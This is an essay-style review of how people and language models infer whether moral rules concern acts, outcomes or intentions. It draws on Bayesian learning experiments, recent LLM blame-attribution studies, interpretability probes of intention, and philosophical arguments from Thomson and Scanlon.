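Suppose a household has a rule about mud on the floor. An act-based rule bans people from bringing mud in, while a result-based rule also bans them from leaving someone else's mud where it is. If a child sees others get into trouble only for bringing mud in, those examples fit both rules.

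Nichols and his co-authors argue that the "size principle" from research on word learning can settle such cases. When two rules fit the examples equally well, the narrower rule gains more support, because the broader one would have allowed a wider range of examples. Suppose there are five ways to bring mud in and five ways to leave it there. Each way of bringing mud in has a 1 in 5 chance of being the next violation the child sees if the rule is act-based, and a 1 in 10 chance if it is result-based. Each example of bringing mud in therefore doubles the odds that the rule is act-based. A child who started with even odds would be 67% sure after one example and 97% sure after five.

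In the experiments described in the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), participants saw examples in which someone did something that caused a particular result. They extended the rule to other acts with similar effects, but not to people who had merely failed to prevent such a result.

*Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that one example was enough to make people think a rule was act-based. One example leaves a good deal of doubt in the mud calculation, so people may expect rules to be act-based before they see any violations. This expectation could be innate, but Ayars and Nichols think people acquire it because most of the rules they learn are act-based. Their finding that exposure to other kinds of rule changed what people expected supports this view. Nichols gives a broader account of moral learning along these lines in *Rational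 rules*.

The event learner could learn the distinction, but the outcome learner could not, however many examples it saw, because every violation ends with mud on the floor. A learner that recognised intentions and saw only deliberate violations might use the size principle again to conclude that accidents are exempt.

These experiments leave out much of what people know about right and wrong, including self-defence, honest mistakes, negligence and the difference between means and side effects. People can learn from a few examples whether a rule covers omissions, but this does not show that they learn all the rest in the same way.

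Other researchers have modelled how people learn morality from others' actions as well as their judgments. Kleiman-Weiner et al. (2017) represent a moral theory as a set of weights on principles for taking other people's interests into account. In their model, a learner infers these weights from a few unreliable observations. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019) also uses Bayesian methods to infer which norms people follow.

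Conduct alone reveals little about the role of intent in moral judgment. Most people avoid harming others most of the time, which fits both a rule against harmful results and a rule against harmful intentions equally well. To tell the two rules apart, a learner needs to know how people react to accidents and failed attempts.

### How language models judge similar stories

Language models have access to much more than outcomes, because the text they learn from often describes what people were thinking and how others judged them. But they may not use this information as people do.

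*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the recent tests, gave 32 models 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame. In one story, a general on an artillery exercise orders a strike on either of two abandoned buildings, unaware that workers are cleaning one of them. The platoon leader knows about the workers but chooses that building anyway. The soldier also knows about them, and the strike injures the workers. The model must rate each man's blame as high, medium, low or none. A rule based only on outcomes would have to blame all three equally, because they were involved in the same injury.

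The best model, Grok-4.3, gave the same answers as the human judges 58% of the time. Its ranking of the people within each story had an average correlation of 0.63 with the human judges' ranking. An outcome rule would rank everyone in a story equally, so the model must have used something besides the outcome.

The human judges were two psychology experts, and Yu and his co-authors kept only the questions the two experts agreed on. The results therefore don't show how closely the models match the public. Every story ends badly, so the test doesn't cover failed attempts. "Intention" here means that the agent acted deliberately, not that he wanted to cause harm.

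The researchers also trained simple classifiers to detect, from the internal activity of five smaller models, whether the person in the story had acted intentionally. In the larger of these models, accuracy approached 90%, where guessing would give 50%. Shifting this activity in the direction associated with intention tended to make the model assign more responsibility and blame, and shifting it the other way tended to reduce them. This suggests that information about intention affects these models' verdicts. Foreknowledge, the measure closest to Cushman's belief factor, was harder to detect and had less consistent effects.

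Models can closely match people's overall judgments and still disagree with them about motives. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) had people and five models judge a physician who either stayed silent about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. In one comparison, the models' average ratings of the physician's character correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.95. The next table shows how much reporting the fraud changed ratings of the physician's motives on a six-point scale.

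| Motive | People | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Hostility or rivalry | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

Every model rated the whistleblower as keener to help others than the silent physician, but people did not. The high correlations are also less informative than they look, because each is computed from only four averages. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had a correlation of 0.92 even though it rated silence (4.09) and going to the newspapers (4.08) almost the same.

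Agreement between people and models may also depend on the question asked. A model that matches people's judgments of wrongness might still fail to match the punishments they choose. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) therefore compares people and models at several stages of a healthcare decision, from judging how responsible someone is for their behaviour, to attributing the disease, to deciding the final allocation.

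Some models also show the side-effect asymmetry. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) used 80 short stories like the one about the chairman to compare six small or medium-sized models before and after fine-tuning, the further training that makes a model follow instructions. The models rated how intentional each side effect was on a scale from 0 to 10. Before fine-tuning, they rated harmful effects between 0.1 points lower and 0.5 points higher than helpful ones. After fine-tuning, they rated harmful effects 1.6 to 6.1 points higher. A group of 22 people who judged 20 of the stories rated harmful effects 3.15 points higher.

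Raimondi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning introduces the asymmetry. But the original models may have mostly failed to follow the question, since they had learned only to continue text. In that case, fine-tuning may have revealed a pattern they had already picked up from human writing.

Another difficulty is that a model's training data may contain the stories used to test it, or something close to them. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that four older models matched human ratings of 30 moral scenarios from earlier research, but did much worse after small changes in wording. For example, people thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than wrongfully convicted ones, while the models rated the two campaigns about the same. Overlap with the training data could explain why the models did well on the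 original scenarios. Training data probably also contains the chairman and trolley stories, or something close to them.

In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated eight experiments with four language models and found that the models' agreement with people varied from one experiment to another.

For a more direct comparison, researchers could give current models newly written stories that follow Cushman's design. They could then calculate how much belief, desire and outcome each contribute to a model's ratings of wrongness and blame, and compare these shares with the human ones.

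### What behaviour reveals about intent

Outside vignettes, people have to infer intentions from what others do and say. Viewers of the animations by Sosa and colleagues, for example, had only the figures' movements to go on. A learner given a sufficiently detailed record of events might therefore do as well as people do, even with a rule that leaves out mental states.

Suppose that in the invented population, 90% of malicious agents do something visible, such as taking aim at the victim, and only 1% of innocent agents do. A rule that condemned everyone who did this would miss 10 malicious acts and condemn nine innocent ones. It would match human verdicts 98.1% of the time, making 19 mistakes, compared with 65 for the outcome rule.

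The sign is useful only because it is much more common among malicious agents. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) give the example of someone who raises a hand and hits a person who has just stood up. The movement could look the same whether the aim was to hit her or to answer a question, so an observer has to rely on other evidence or on assumptions about what people usually want. In all 11 trolley cases, participants were more likely to think the agent acted to save people than to kill, although his action did both.

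A longer record would often help, because it might show that Grace read a label marked "poison", bought the powder under a false name or lied about it afterwards. These actions have little in common except what they suggest about her beliefs and aims. A learner that treated each one as a separate warning sign would need examples of each, while one that inferred what Grace believed could understand a new clue the first time it appeared.

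The two kinds of learner might therefore do equally well on familiar cases but differ on unfamiliar ones, and when people have a reason to hide what they are doing. If taking aim always led to punishment, malicious agents would try to make their shots look accidental, and aiming would become a less reliable sign of malice. A learner that understood why these agents had taken aim before would be more likely to work out what they might do instead.

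### Whether intent should matter

A rule can depart from human verdicts without being mistaken. People's judgments can depend on hindsight, dislike of the agent or how physically direct the harm was, and people reject some of these influences when they notice them. Verdicts also vary between societies. A rule that treats accidents as worse than failed attempts conflicts with most North Americans' verdicts but fits the average Yasawan ratings of badness.

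Some philosophers go further and deny that intent affects whether an act is permissible. Judith Jarvis Thomson asks how a doctor should decide whether to give a dying patient a painkiller that will also shorten the patient's life. The doctor should think about the patient's pain, wishes and alternatives. It would be strange to tell her that she may give the drug if she intends only to relieve pain but must withhold it if she would be glad of the death.

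T. M. Scanlon separates whether an act is permissible from what it shows about the person who does it. If a doctor gives the right drug out of malice, her attitude to the patient is badly wrong, but giving the drug may still be permissible. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues cite Scanlon when they write that people can do the right thing for the wrong reasons.

Thomson also used a loop case to challenge the idea that the difference between means and side effects matters morally. She argued that adding an extra stretch of track behind the one person could hardly make it wrong to turn the trolley. The trolley experiments show that many people disagree, since fewer approved of Ned's action than of Oscar's, but this does not show that Thomson is wrong.

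In another trolley case, the agent's plan seems to matter even before anyone knows the outcome. A trolley is heading for one person, and the agent can switch it onto a track with five people. Further along is a second switch that would send it onto an empty track. Kleiman-Weiner and his co-authors expect people to find the first switch permissible only if the agent also intends to use the second.

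Scanlon has a reply, because he accepts that intentions can matter as evidence of what will happen. An agent who plans to use the second switch will probably save everyone, while one who doesn't will probably kill five people. On his view, the expected deaths explain the difference, and the intention matters only because it helps predict them. Those who think intent matters in itself need a case in which two agents will do exactly the same things with the same effects, yet one of them acts impermissibly.

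In Cushman's permissibility condition, participants' ratings depended on the agent's desire as well as belief, contrary to Thomson and Scanlon's view. The effect of desire conflicts with that view more clearly than the effect of belief does, because what an agent believes may affect what it is reasonable to expect of them. Some participants may have used the permissibility scale to say what they thought of Jenny as a person, which is the confusion Scanlon warns against.

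Even if Thomson and Scanlon are right about permissibility, intent can still matter to blame and to judgments of character. Their view also gives little support to an outcome-only rule. Suppose two patients die in the same risky operation, one after agreeing to it and the other after refusing. The surgeons may have had equally good intentions, but the second surgeon had no right to operate. A rule based only on the deaths would give both cases the same verdict.
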